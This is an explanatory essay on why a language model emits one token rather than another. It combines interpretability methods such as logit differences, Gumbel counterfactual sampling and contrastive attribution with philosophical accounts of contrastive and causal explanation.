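# Explaining why a language model emits one token rather than another

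## How a language model arrives at a token, and what there is to explain

A language model is a computer program that continues a text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, a sampling routine picks one, and the program adds it to the text and starts again. Chatbots such as ChatGPT produce whole essays this way. Developers train the model by adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, until it predicts large amounts of existing text well. They don't write the rules by which one token follows another, so nobody can explain a particular word by pointing to a line of code.

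A doctor who gets "benign" from a model will want to know why the model did not emit "malignant". The emitted token is the target, and the token it is compared with is the alternative, or in the research literature the foil. Researchers start from the same account of how a model produces a token, but they disagree about what would answer the doctor. Some look for a difference in the input that would have changed the output, some for the chain of steps inside the model, and some for a plain sentence that a person can use.

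### From prompt to token

The system splits the user's text, called the prompt, into tokens and turns each token into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. Each position in the text has its own internal state, which starts as the vector for the token at that position. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current systems, the states then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the current states and adds the result to them. The final state at any position is therefore the sum of its starting vector and everything the layers added.

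Each layer has an attention step, which moves information between positions. At the last position, this step computes a weight for each earlier position and adds a weighted mixture of their information to the current state. This is how the state at the end of "My favorite color is" can carry information about the word "color". The rest of the layer is a small network that processes each position separately.

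After the last layer, the model compares the final state at the last position with a stored vector for every token in the vocabulary. Each comparison yields one raw score, the logit. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, give the formula, which in simplified notation is

logit(w) = e(w) · h + b(w)

where h is the final state, e(w) is the stored vector for token w, and b(w) is a constant for that token. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities:

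P(w) = exp(logit(w) / T) / the sum of exp(logit(v) / T) over all tokens v

T is the temperature, which the operator of the system sets. A high temperature makes the probabilities more even, and a low one concentrates them on the most likely token.

Chance enters only at this step, when the sampler draws one token at random in proportion to the probabilities. Many systems first discard the unlikely tokens. "Top-k" sampling keeps the k most likely tokens, and "top-p" sampling keeps the most likely tokens until their combined probability passes a threshold p. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, cite evidence that models perform worse when forced to emit tokens deterministically, which is one reason to sample at random.

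The new token is added to the text, and the procedure runs again on the longer text until the sampler draws a special token that ends the output. The model keeps no record of how close an earlier draw was or which other tokens could have been drawn. If the tenth token was an unlikely one, it is still part of the input for the eleventh and later tokens, like any other token.

### An example with two candidates

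Chatzi and colleagues use the question "What is your favorite color?" and a reply that begins "My favorite color is". Suppose, with invented numbers, that "blue" has a logit of 5 as the next token and "purple" has a logit of 3. Their probabilities have the same denominator, which cancels when one is divided by the other, so the odds of "blue" against "purple" are exp((5 − 3) / T), where T is the temperature. These odds don't depend on the logits of other tokens, and adding 10 to both logits wouldn't change them. Research comparing a target token with an alternative therefore usually uses the logit difference, here 2, which equals the natural logarithm of the odds at temperature 1.

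| Temperature | Odds, "blue" to "purple" | Chance of "blue" if only these two can occur |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 55 to 1 | 98% |
| 1 | about 7.4 to 1 | 88% |
| 2 | about 2.7 to 1 | 73% |

The network's computation is the same in all three rows, but "purple" comes up about 27 times in 100 at temperature 2 and only rarely at temperature 0.5. The operator's choice of temperature can therefore be part of the explanation for a token, even though the setting has nothing to do with colours. At temperature 0, the convention is to skip the draw and take the token with the highest logit.

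We can split the logit difference of 2 into contributions from the model's components. The final state is a sum of these contributions, and each logit is a weighted sum over that state, so the logit difference is also a sum of contributions. (Most models rescale the state just before computing the logits, but the split holds if we fix the scale at its value in the run.) Suppose three components supply the whole difference, contributing +3, −1.5 and +0.5, where positive numbers favour "blue".

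This describes the computation exactly but does not yet explain the choice. We can't tell from the +3 what in the prompt the first component responded to, or whether it would have pushed just as hard towards "blue" after a question about fruit. We also can't tell from the three numbers what would happen if we removed that component, because later components compute their contributions from a state that already includes the earlier ones. If the other two contributions stayed the same, the difference would fall to −1 and "purple" would be ahead at 2.7 to 1. If the second component produced its −1.5 only because the first had added its +3, removing the first would take away both, leaving a difference of +0.5 and "blue" ahead at about 1.6 to 1. How we divide the total is also partly a choice, since a component that contributes +3 may consist of one part that contributes +7 and another that contributes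 −4. Attribution graphs, which are diagrams that trace contributions like these back through many layers, have the same problems.

### What makes something a cause

The list of contributions contains no information about what would have happened if something had been different. The philosopher James Woodward built his account of causal explanation on that kind of information. In his view, something is a cause if an intervention on it would change the outcome. An intervention is a deliberate change to that one thing, with the rest of the system left to respond. Explaining an outcome then means showing what it depended on. Elliott Sober, in *Contrastive Causal Explanation and the Explanatoriness of Deterministic and Probabilistic Hypotheses Theories*, uses a probabilistic version, in which an event is a cause if switching the system to it from some other event would raise the probability of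 the effect. This version suits language models because an intervention can greatly change a token's probability without changing which token the model emits.

Language models are unusually good subjects for this sort of test because a researcher who has the weights can rerun a model with a single word replaced or a single component switched off, and read the logit difference each time. Jin (2024), in *Causality for Natural Language Processing*, divides the work into studies that inspect and alter the model's internal states and studies that alter its inputs and observe how the outputs change.

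Changing one part of a model's output and regenerating the rest can reveal a dependence that doesn't show up as a correlation. Chatzi and colleagues had Meta's open-weight Llama 3 8B-Instruct generate census records for fictional people, with attributes such as age, sex, occupation and income. In the 114 records they kept, men and women had exactly the same median income. The researchers then switched the sex in each record and regenerated what came after it, holding the sampler's randomness fixed. With their sex switched, most of the men had the same income or a lower one, and most of the women had the same income or a higher one. The generated incomes therefore depended on sex despite the equal medians. The effect was moderate and the sample is small, so the result is weak evidence about bias in language models generally.

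Correlations mislead in the other direction too. A component may be active every time a model emits "blue" but contribute nothing to that output, because it responds to the same words in the prompt that another component uses to produce it. Switching the component off would show this, which observation alone cannot do.

Ravfogel and colleagues complain that work on language models uses causal vocabulary loosely, and they return to a three-level hierarchy from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The lowest level, association, covers patterns in what one observes. The next, intervention, covers how a system behaves after a change. The highest, counterfactuals, covers what would have happened in a particular past event if one thing had been different. Ravfogel and colleagues stress the difference between the upper two levels. Altering a model and sampling from it again produces a new text from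 a changed model. This new text is not evidence of what the earlier text would have been with that change, because the random draws also differ.

### The probabilities and the draw

"Why 'blue' rather than 'purple'?" therefore combines two questions. The first is why the model gave "blue" a probability of 88% and "purple" 12%. The computation up to the softmax involves no chance, and we can intervene on everything that determines those probabilities (the prompt, the weights, the temperature). The second is why sampling from those probabilities produced "blue".

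Philosophers argued over this second matter long before language models existed, mostly using radioactive atoms as their example. David Lewis, in *Causal Explanation* (1986), held that to explain an event is to give some information about its causal history. He noticed that people often explain chance events but are reluctant to explain why a chance process had one outcome rather than another. Lewis thought both reactions were right because they concern different questions. We can answer a plain "why?" with something from the event's causal history, and a chance event has one. To answer "why this rather than that?", we need something in the actual history that would have been missing from the history of the alternative. The philosopher Peter Lipton phrases this condition as a cause of the one that would not have been a cause of the other. A chance process provides no such difference. If the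 model had produced "purple", the prompt, the weights and the 12% probability of "purple" would all have been the same. Lewis adds that the size of the probabilities makes no difference, so on his view we can't explain why one outcome occurred rather than the other even when the odds are 99 to 1.

For the plain question, Lewis recommends a form of answer that he takes from Peter Railton. Railton (1978) argued that explaining a chance event requires an account of the chance mechanism that produced it. It doesn't require showing that the event was to be expected, so improbable events can be explained as well as probable ones. In Lewis's summary, the explanation first derives the event's chance from laws and particular facts, then adds that the event occurred. For a token, the explanation would derive the 88% chance of "blue" from the prompt and weights, by way of the logits, then add that "blue"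 came up.

Christopher Hitchcock (1999), in *Contrastive Explanation and the Demons of Determinism*, called this compromise untenable. He argued that if chance events can be explained at all, then so can the fact that one of them happened rather than another. On his test, as Sober sets it out, a factor is relevant to the contrast if knowing about it changes the probability of the target, given that either the target or the alternative occurred.

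Hitchcock's test fits language models well, because the probability of "blue", given that the token was either "blue" or "purple", depends only on the temperature and the difference between the two tokens' logits. Suppose that mentioning the sea in the prompt raises the logit of "blue" relative to "purple", moving the difference from 0 to 2. At temperature 1, the conditional probability of "blue" rises from 50% to 88%, so by the test the mention of the sea is relevant to why the model emitted "blue" rather than "purple", even though the token was drawn at random.

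Sober objects that the test treats both outcomes alike. The mention of the sea changes the conditional probability of "purple" by just as much, in the opposite direction. If "purple" had come up, the sea would count as relevant to that contrast too, although it made "purple" less likely. He thinks this kind of relevance is not enough for an explanation, which must cite something that separates the two outcomes. On his rule, an explanation of the contrast must describe what caused the target to occur and the alternative not to, and it must give the target the higher probability. So with the odds at 7.4 to 1, Sober can explain "blue" rather than "purple" when "blue" comes up, but cannot explain the reverse when "purple" does. Lewis cannot explain either outcome, while on Hitchcock's test the sea is relevant to both.

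The philosophers' disagreement matters less than it might suggest, at least for anyone studying a model, because all three could accept the same logits, the same effect of the sea on the odds, and the same random draw. If the doctor wants to know what tilted the odds towards "benign", Hitchcock's test picks out the right facts, and most experiments on language models can supply them. If she wants to know why this particular draw fell as it did, Lewis is right that the logits don't contain the answer. *The Explanation of Chance Events*, a reply to Lewis, similarly argues that even a good explanation doesn't remove chance, because an event whose chance is already fixed at some moment before it happens still happens, in a sense, for no reason. For a token, that moment falls between the softmax and the draw.

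### Recording the noise

A language model differs from Lewis's atoms, however, because a computer's random numbers usually come from a generator that follows a fixed rule, and anyone who knows the generator's internal state can predict them. Whether such a process involves chance is disputed. Lyon (2010), in *Deterministic probability*, argues that the probabilities in deterministic theories such as classical statistical mechanics are neither chances nor mere degrees of belief, but a third kind. Whether or not the process counts as chance, the "blue" run and the "purple" run do differ in their causal histories, because they used different random numbers.

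This requires a sampler that keeps the randomness separate from everything else, which the Gumbel-max trick provides. For every token in the vocabulary, the sampler draws an independent noise value from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long upper tail. It adds each value to the token's logit (divided by the temperature, if that is not 1) and emits the token with the highest total. Each token is then emitted with exactly its softmax probability. In the two-candidate case, "blue" wins whenever the noise for "purple" exceeds the noise for "blue" by less than 2, which happens with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−2)), or 88%.

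The randomness is now in a list of numbers, and once those are given, a fixed rule determines the token. Suppose the logits are 5 for "blue" and 3 for "purple", and the noise is 0.2 and 1.1. The totals are 5.2 and 4.1, so the model emits "blue". If a different prompt had cut the logit difference to 1, with logits of 4 and 3, the totals would have been 4.2 and 4.1, and the token would still have been "blue". With a difference of 0.5, it would have been "purple". For this draw, "blue" wins whenever its logit lead is more than 0.9. If the noise for "purple" had been 2.5, "purple" would have won with the original logits, 5.5 to 5.2. We could then explain why the less likely token came out rather than "blue", because the noise gap of 2.3 outweighed the logit gap of 2. This fits Sober's main thesis that a true deterministic theory explains every contrast among the outcomes it covers, while a true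 probabilistic theory often cannot. But the explanation is thin, because the noise doesn't represent anything and learning its value wouldn't satisfy a user.

In practice, this helps answer questions about whole texts. Chatzi and colleagues ask what the rest of an output would have been if one token in it had been different. To answer this, they have to change the token and make the sampler use the same random numbers at each step as it did the first time. Restarting with the same random seed doesn't work, because the altered text is fed in as input of a different length, so the random numbers no longer line up with the same steps. Their method saves the state of the random number generator at each step and regenerates the noise from it, which takes far less memory than storing a noise value for every token in the vocabulary.

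One experiment used a short story by Llama 3 8B-Instruct about a Captain Lyra, who finds a magical island and loses everything. The experiment renamed her Maeve and regenerated the story. With fresh sampling noise, the new story diverged from the original within a few tokens. With the original noise, it followed the original nearly word for word until the captain sighted the island, but then Maeve wished for her lost love and got him back. Only the second comparison isolates the effect of the name, which was larger than one would guess. In a larger test with 2,000 prompts and two models, reusing the noise consistently kept the regenerated text closer to the original than fresh sampling did.

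Often nobody saved the noise. Ravfogel and colleagues, working independently at the same time, infer it afterwards. The generated text rules out many noise values (if "blue" appeared, its total must have been the highest), and their algorithm samples from the rest. They used it to see how particular sentences would have read if the model had been edited, and found that edits meant to be narrow had wider effects. Interventions that targeted gender also changed completions unrelated to gender.

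All these answers depend on an assumption about the noise, because samplers that produce the same probabilities can differ in what they would have emitted otherwise. Suppose tokens A, B and C have probabilities of 30%, 30% and 40%. A common kind of sampler lays them end to end on a line from 0 to 1, draws a random number, and emits the token on which it lands. A draw of 0.35 gives B. If a change in the prompt moves the probabilities to 40%, 50% and 10%, A's stretch extends to 0.4, so the same draw gives A, even though B's probability grew more. A Gumbel sampler that had emitted B could not switch to A here, because it has a property called counterfactual stability, which means that it switches only to a token whose probability has grown by a larger factor than the original token's.

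No experiment on the model's probabilities can decide between the two samplers. Ravfogel and colleagues admit that two causal models can agree about every intervention and still differ in their counterfactuals, and they defend the Gumbel choice by its simplicity and long use in research on human decisions. Chatzi and colleagues note that other researchers have questioned whether stability is always desirable, and that top-k and top-p sampling can break it. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) points out another drawback, which is that counterfactuals of this kind always raise the probability of the token that actually appeared. In the colour example, suppose that "blue" came up and that a changed prompt would have made the two logits equal. Fresh sampling would give "blue" a probability of 50%. The Gumbel counterfactual gives it 57%, because the first result is evidence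 that the noise favoured "blue".

If a system sampled with Gumbel noise and someone saved the random number generator's states, there is a factual answer about what that system would have output under different conditions. When the sampler is unknown, the answer depends partly on the noise model the researcher assumes.

### Why temperature 0 can still vary

Even at temperature 0, the same prompt often gives different text on different runs, although decoding always takes the token with the highest logit instead of sampling. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a Thinking Machines post by Horace He from September 2025, traces this to how servers do arithmetic.

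Computers store such numbers with limited precision and round after each addition, so the order of addition can affect the result. In the post's example, adding 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracting 10^20 gives 0, while doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. The post attributes the variation between runs to the way servers process many users' requests together in batches. The size of the batch affects the order of the additions for each request, so other users' traffic can change the last digits of a request's logits. Many engineers instead blame the unpredictable timing of parallel processors, but the post rejects this explanation because the operations in a model's forward pass give identical results when repeated on identical inputs.

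To measure the effect, Thinking Machines generated 1,000 completions of "Tell me about Richard Feynman" at temperature 0 with a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 agreed for the first 102 tokens, through the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". When the team replaced the arithmetic routines with versions that add in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 completions were identical. The replacements were slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42 with the faster of the team's two versions.

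By Woodward's standard, the batch size was a cause of the 8 odd completions, and the experiment shows this with a clean intervention. But batch size is a poor explanation of why the model emitted "New York City" rather than "Queens". Rounding errors can change which token is emitted only when two logits are almost equal, so it is more useful to explain how the model produced such a small logit difference between these two continuations.

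## The view that the answer is a difference in what the model was given

Suppose the doctor gives a model a written scan report and gets "benign". She changes only "smooth margin" to "irregular margin" and runs the model again at temperature 0. Now it emits "malignant". She has learned something about why the first answer was "benign" without seeing the weights, and a colleague who doubts her can repeat the test in a minute.

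On one view, every explanation of why a model emitted token A rather than B should cite a difference in what the model was given. Someone who asks that question wants to know what made the difference, and if the weights, temperature and sampling noise stay the same, two runs can give different tokens only if their prompts differ, ignoring rounding errors. Finding that difference also gives the user something to act on, since few things are as easy to change as a word in a prompt. Lipton makes a similar link between explanation and control in *What Good Is an Explanation?* He tentatively suggests that causes explain their effects because they make a difference, which also means that someone could in principle have used them to prevent the effect.

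### The difference condition

Lewis required an explanation of "why this rather than that?" to cite a cause of the actual outcome that would not have been a cause of the alternative. In *Making a Difference*, Lipton uses Lewis's own example to argue that this test accepts causes that don't explain the contrast. Lewis went to Monash University rather than to Oxford in 1979 because Monash invited him. If Oxford had invited him too, the Monash invitation would still pass the test, since it would be a cause of his going to Monash and would not have been a cause of his going to Oxford. But it would not explain why he went to Monash rather than to Oxford.

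Lipton's replacement, from his 1990 essay *Contrastive Explanation*, is called the difference condition. To explain why P happened rather than Q, we must cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of Q not happening. Whether a cause meets this condition depends on the comparison. In Lipton's standard example, Smith got paresis, a partial paralysis that can follow untreated syphilis, and Jones did not. If Smith had syphilis and Jones didn't, the syphilis explains why Smith rather than Jones got paresis. But if a third man, Doe, had syphilis without getting paresis, Smith's syphilis doesn't explain why Smith rather than Doe got paresis.

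Lipton points out that this is close to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, the logic of a controlled experiment. If two cases share every plausible cause except one, and the effect occurs only where that one is present, we may infer that it is a cause. Prompts suit the method well because we know exactly how they differ. If a model continues "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking" and "Can you stop the baby from" with "crying", the only difference between the prompts is that one has "dog" where the other has "baby".

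A user usually has only one prompt, though, and "barking" and "crying" were candidates for the same position in it. Lipton concedes that his condition works smoothly only where there are two actual cases to compare. A rise in temperature explains why the mercury in a thermometer rose rather than fell, but there was no second thermometer in which the temperature stayed the same. He gets round this by treating Jones as a stand-in. The ideal experiment would compare Smith with himself, to find out how things would have been different if he had not contracted paresis. Nobody can do that, so we look for somebody similar. We can come much closer to the ideal experiment with a language model, because we can run the same weights on the same prompt with one word changed and reuse the same random numbers.

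*Explanation's Many Contrasts* instead treats the question about Smith and Jones as asking about two facts, that Smith got paresis and that Jones did not, and argues that a single generalisation linking paresis to syphilis explains both. We ask about the pair because the cases looked alike but turned out differently. If that is right, the comparison between the dog prompt and the baby prompt also relies on a generalisation, something like "in this model, mentioning a dog favours 'barking'", and one pair of runs is weak evidence for it.

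### Scoring the words of a prompt

The doctor knew which words to change, but with a long prompt we may not. Researchers then use attribution, which gives every input token a score for its contribution to the output. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, adapted three existing attribution methods to compare a target token with an alternative. We can describe the two more informative methods using the logit difference between these tokens, D(x), for a prompt x.

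Erasure is the simpler method. We replace the vector for one input token with zeros, run the model again, and see how far D falls:

erasure score of token i = D(x) − D(x with token i zeroed)

If D is 2 with "dog" in the prompt and 0.5 without it, "dog" scores 1.5. The method needs an extra run for every token, so long prompts take a lot of compute.

Gradient times input estimates something similar from a single run. The gradient of D with respect to a token's vector is a list of numbers, one for each number in the vector, giving the rate at which D would change if we nudged that number slightly. We multiply each rate by the number itself and add up the products:

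gradient-times-input score of token i = (gradient of D with respect to xᵢ) · xᵢ

where xᵢ is the token's vector. If D changed at a constant rate all the way down to zero, and the other tokens had no effect on that rate, the two methods would agree. Real networks bend, so they often don't. The third method takes only the size of the gradient, and therefore can't tell a word that favours the target from a word that favours the alternative.

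The contrastive score for gradient times input is just the ordinary score for the target's logit minus the ordinary score for the alternative's, because the gradient of a difference is the difference of the gradients. Erasure has the same property. This subtraction explains the result of Yin and Neubig's main example, in which GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, continues "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". Here is how it might go, with invented scores for three of the words:

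| Input word | Score for "barking" | "barking" rather than "crying" | "barking" rather than "walking" |
|---|---|---|---|
| stop | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| dog | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| from | 3.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The ordinary score correctly singles out "from", but this is unhelpful because "from" needs a verb ending in "-ing" after it, and "crying" and "walking" fit as well as "barking" does. Nearly all of the 3.0 therefore disappears when we subtract. The remaining scores fit Yin and Neubig's reading of their actual scores. The word "dog" favours "barking" over "crying", which is less typical of dogs, and "stop" favours "barking" over "walking", which people less often want to stop. As in the example of Smith, Jones and Doe, the explanation depends on which alternative we compare.

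To test this on more than one sentence, Yin and Neubig used minimal pairs from BLiMP, in which one sentence is grammatical and the other isn't. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", the word "teenagers" rules out "herself". They wrote rules to pick out the deciding word in 12 types of sentence, then checked whether the attribution scores for GPT-2 and a similar model, GPT-Neo, ranked that word highly. The contrastive scores did so more often than the ordinary ones, which didn't always do better than random numbers. For most methods, the advantage grew with the distance between the deciding word and the target, as we would expect if ordinary scores mostly favor the nearest words.

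This test assumes that the model relies on the word that grammatically determines the answer. The model could instead produce "themselves" because of something else in the input. An accurate attribution would then fail the test, and an inaccurate one that credited the expected word would pass.

Another of their experiments is less exposed to that problem because it didn't fix in advance which input words should matter. They computed contrastive scores for common target words against 10,000 alternatives, then grouped the alternatives with similar scores. The female pronouns fell into one group when the target was "he", as did plural nouns when the target was a singular noun. So GPT-2 seems to use similar evidence to reject "she" and "her", which supports the generalisations that a single pair of prompts can't establish. Some of the evidence was odd. In one sentence about physics, "relativity"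 helped distinguish "black" from the other colours, presumably because GPT-2 had seen a lot of text about black holes.

### Whether the scores help anyone

Yin and Neubig also tested whether the scores help people predict the model's choices, a property called simulatability. They showed 10 graduate students in machine learning the beginning of a sentence, two candidate words and, in most conditions, a highlighted map of attribution scores. The students were asked which word GPT-2 had given the higher probability. Each student worked through 10 word pairs with 40 sentences per pair, for 4,000 judgements in total. GPT-2 was right in exactly half the sentences, so a student could not do well just by choosing the correct word.

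| Explanation shown | Accuracy overall | When GPT-2 was right | When GPT-2 was wrong | Students found it useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | 74.5% | 48.3% | – |
| Gradient times input | 64.0% | 78.3% | 49.8% | 62.1% |
| Contrastive gradient times input | 65.6% | 79.0% | 52.3% | 63.9% |
| Erasure | 63.1% | 79.0% | 47.3% | 46.5% |
| Contrastive erasure | 64.6% | 77.0% | 52.3% | 64.9% |

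The contrastive version of gradient times input gained 1.6 points over the ordinary one, or 13 more correct answers out of about 800 judgements per condition. If we treat the judgements as independent, the margin of error on that difference is nearly 5 points. Yin and Neubig report that the gain is statistically significant in a model that allows for differences between students and between word pairs. Their analysis is better than my calculation from the raw percentages, but the effect is small either way.

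The fourth column is more discouraging than the overall figures. When GPT-2 had chosen the wrong word, students were right 48% of the time without an explanation and 52% of the time with the best explanations, both close to what they would have scored by guessing. They seem to have relied mostly on their own knowledge of English and learned little from the highlights about where GPT-2 would go wrong, which is when an explanation would be most valuable. They liked the contrastive version of erasure much more than the ordinary one, but it made them only 1.5 points more accurate.

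A highlight leaves a lot out, which may be part of the reason. If "dog" lights up, the reader doesn't know whether it mattered that the word refers to an animal, that it is singular, or that it often appears near "barking". Lipton illustrates the general problem with a fire caused by decayed insulation, where an accident report mentions the decay on page 17. "The event on page 17" picks out the right cause but explains nothing, because it leaves out what about the event made the difference. In a prompt, replacing "dog" with "dogs", "wolf" and "cat" in turn would separate the possibilities.

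The study also used a model that made grammatical mistakes, which gave the students something to detect. Current models rarely confuse "himself" with "herself", and people ask about longer and less clear-cut choices, so I wouldn't assume the percentages would be the same, higher or lower for them.

### Editing the prompt without access to the model

Computing gradients requires the model's weights, but many of the most widely used models are available only through a chat window or a paid interface. *CELL your Model* (2024) presents a method that requires only sending prompts and reading replies. Its explanations follow the form of the doctor's experiment: the model gave this reply because, with a slightly different prompt, it would have given one that contradicts the original or that the user would like less.

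A program searches for the modification by repeatedly editing the prompt, sending it to the model, and measuring how far the new reply is from the original, until the distance is large enough. One version of the algorithm finds contrasts effectively but needs many calls to the model. The other limits the number of calls, which makes it practical for long prompts. Because the method compares whole replies, it doesn't need a named alternative token, but it does need a measure of distance that is meaningful to the user, such as whether one reply contradicts the other.

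The explanation depends on the choice of measure, so a user who cares about politeness and a user who cares about medical accuracy will get different edits for the same reply. The search also works backward from effect to cause, starting with a different reply and looking for a prompt that would have produced it. Lipton, following Lewis, notes that backward questions tend to be vaguer than questions about what follows from a given change. If a match hadn't lit, perhaps nobody had struck it, or perhaps it was damp. Likewise, many small edits to the scan report might have produced "malignant", and the program returns whichever one it reaches. That edit does make a difference to the reply, but it needn't be the only one that does, or the one a doctor would care about.

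Because replies are sampled, a single changed reply is weak evidence that the edit mattered. The user has to run both prompts several times and compare how often each reply comes up.

### The Attribution Contract

So far the prompt has been the only input. But after its first token, a model also reads its own earlier output, and this makes attribution scores easy to misread. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, argues that a score has no fixed meaning until the researcher has made five choices, which together he calls a contract:

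- the score to explain, such as the target's logit or its probability
- what to hold fixed
- the output to explain, which may be one token or a whole passage
- the process that generates the text, for instance one token after another
- which inputs are eligible to receive a share of the credit

Nguyen's example is a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". If all the earlier text can receive credit for "noir", much of the credit goes to "Le chien est", because those words make an adjective likely. If only the prompt can receive credit and the French words stay fixed, most of it goes to "black". Both results are correct, but only the second shows where the meaning of "noir" came from.

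To see how much this matters, Nguyen had OLMoE-1B-7B, a small open model, answer 120 factual questions in up to 16 tokens each. He scored the inputs with Integrated Gradients, a method related to gradient times input. It averages the gradients over small steps from a blank baseline to the actual prompt, instead of using only the gradient at the prompt. When every input was eligible, the model's own earlier tokens received 29% of the attribution, the question 25%, and the system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions, 10%. The remaining 36% went to the markers that the chat format adds, much of it to the opening marker, which carries no content.

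The scores measure which parts of the available text helped to predict the next token, and the model's earlier tokens do help. They don't measure how much the answer depended on the question, which may have shaped those earlier tokens. Nguyen calls it the self-attribution fallacy to conclude from the 29% that the model was relying on its own words and that the question mattered less. When he made the earlier tokens ineligible, the ranking of the prompt tokens changed as well, and on average only 56% of the top five stayed the same.

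The mistake has practical consequences. Suppose a model summarises a document and includes a fact that isn't in the document, and a developer finds that most of the attribution falls on the summary's own earlier words. She might conclude that the document played no part and try to fix how the model generates text. If she instead restricts the attribution to the document, she might find a misleading sentence that triggered the error.

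Nguyen acknowledges that holding the earlier tokens fixed has a drawback too, since the scores then cover only what the prompt contributes given those tokens. If the prompt had been about a cat, the model would have written "Le chat est", but a score for "noir" with "Le chien est" in place leaves out the prompt's influence on those earlier tokens. To include it, a researcher has to change the prompt and let the model write everything again, as Chatzi and colleagues did with their census records.

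Even the choice between a token's logit and its probability changes the result. The rankings of prompt tokens for the logit and for the logarithm of the probability had a correlation of only 0.57. A little algebra shows why they differ. At temperature 1,

gradient of log P(t) = the sum over all tokens v of P(v) × gradient of [logit(t) − logit(v)]

Each term on the right is a contrastive explanation, "why t rather than v?", weighted by the probability of v. Explaining the log-probability of "blue" therefore means comparing it with every other token at once. In the earlier example, where "purple" had the other 12%, every gradient-times-input score for the log-probability of "blue" would be 0.12 times the score for "blue" rather than "purple". With thousands of alternatives, each score combines thousands of comparisons that are hard to separate, which is a good reason to name the alternative.

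### Differences in the training data

A changed prompt can show that "dog" favours "barking" in a particular model, but not why, because the disposition was in the weights before anyone wrote the prompt. Jin and Harrasse, in *Towards a Causal Mechanistic Understanding of Language Models*, give a case where the prompt and the model's training favour different answers. The prompt "Redefine pi as 500", followed by a question about pi's first digit, favours 5, while what the model learned in training favours 3. In November 2023, GPT-3.5 got this wrong. In related experiments, they swapped the redefined word for others that were more or less similar to the remembered one, and counted how often the model gave the remembered answer. They conclude that memorised facts have a stronger influence in larger models.

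To explain "3" rather than "5" we would have to mention the training text, and the difference condition extends to it naturally. We ask what the model would have emitted if certain documents had been missing. The direct test is to remove them, train the model again, and compare. Nobody can afford to do that for each document in the training data of a large model, so researchers estimate the result with influence functions. Suppose we give one training document z slightly more weight. The logit difference D then changes at a rate of about

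−(gradient of D) · H⁻¹ · (gradient of the loss on z)

where the loss measures how badly the model predicts z, both gradients are with respect to the weights, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the total training loss. The gradient of the loss gives the direction in which z pushes the weights, H⁻¹ corrects for how strongly the rest of the data resists that push, and the gradient of D converts the movement into a change in the output. For a network with billions of weights, H is far too large to compute, so everything depends on approximating it. Roger Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic did this in 2023 for models with up to 52 billion weights, in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*. They found that the influential documents for larger models were related to the output more by theme than by wording. But influence fell to nearly zero when key phrases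 appeared in the reverse order, which suggests that the models had learned something narrower than the fact itself.

OLMoTrace, a tool that the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, needs less computation. It searches the full training data of the institute's open models for passages that match parts of an output word for word. A match proves that the model had the chance to learn the phrase, but not that it would have written anything different without that document. For a common phrase, it almost certainly would not have. Lipton gives a similar example of a rabbit killed by a fox in an area where foxes are plentiful. That fox's movements are a poor explanation of the death, since another fox would probably have killed the rabbit anyway. The size of the fox population explains it better. Likewise, the explanation for "barking" after "dog" is the frequency of the phrase across the training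 data, not any single document.

Retraining remains possible for small models. Jin and Harrasse describe four GPT-2 models that their group trained on mixtures of English, French, German, Arabic and Chinese, with the share of English ranging from 90% down to 20%. In all four, the middle layers combined information from different languages in a shared form, which largely rules out the dominance of English in the training data as the cause. This result concerns internal activity, but the same design would work for a choice between two tokens. Their group also has a method called STRIDE, which its title describes as "sparse recovery from subset perturbations". The general idea of sparse recovery is to change subsets of the data and work out which few examples account for the changes in output. That saves a great deal of computing when only a few examples matter, but it should struggle when many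 do.

### What attribution scores can't predict

The difference view is appealing because its claims are about what would happen if something changed, so it is a serious problem if attribution scores don't support such claims. Blair Bilodeau and colleagues proved a result of this kind in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2024). As Nguyen summarises it, attribution methods that are "complete" and "linear" can do no better than random guessing on some well-defined tasks. One is finding out whether a model relies on an irrelevant cue. Another is finding a change to the input that would produce a different decision, which is close to what the doctor did.

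A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the output for the actual input and the output for the baseline. It is linear if the scores for a sum of two outputs are the sums of their separate scores. Integrated Gradients is designed to have both properties. But a complete method can give a word the same score in two models that respond to it differently. Suppose the word is the only input, and D is 0 when it is blank and 2 when it is fully present. In one model, D rises steadily from 0 to 2 as we fade the word in. In the other, D climbs to 3 at the halfway point and then falls back to 2. A complete method has to give the word a score of 2 in both models, but if we weaken the word slightly, D goes down in the first and up in the second. The score of 2 correctly describes the effect of blanking the word out, but we can't infer from it the effect of any other change,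 such as replacing "dog" with "cat".

Nguyen replies that the theorem covers fewer cases than it might seem to. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks. As Integrated Gradients moves from the baseline to the real prompt, the choice of sub-networks changes abruptly, and gradients don't capture these jumps. With 200 steps, the median gap between the sum of the scores and the actual change in the output was 47%. Freezing the choice reduced it to 17%. Since the method isn't complete on this model, the theorem doesn't apply.

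That is a weak defence, because a method can still fail even if the proof of failure doesn't apply to it. His other evidence is better. When he removed input tokens in order of their attribution, the target's logit fell faster than with random orders for 91% of targets. When he added tokens back in that order, the ranking beat random orders for 78%. So the scores contain information about which tokens matter on this model, at least for removing and restoring them.

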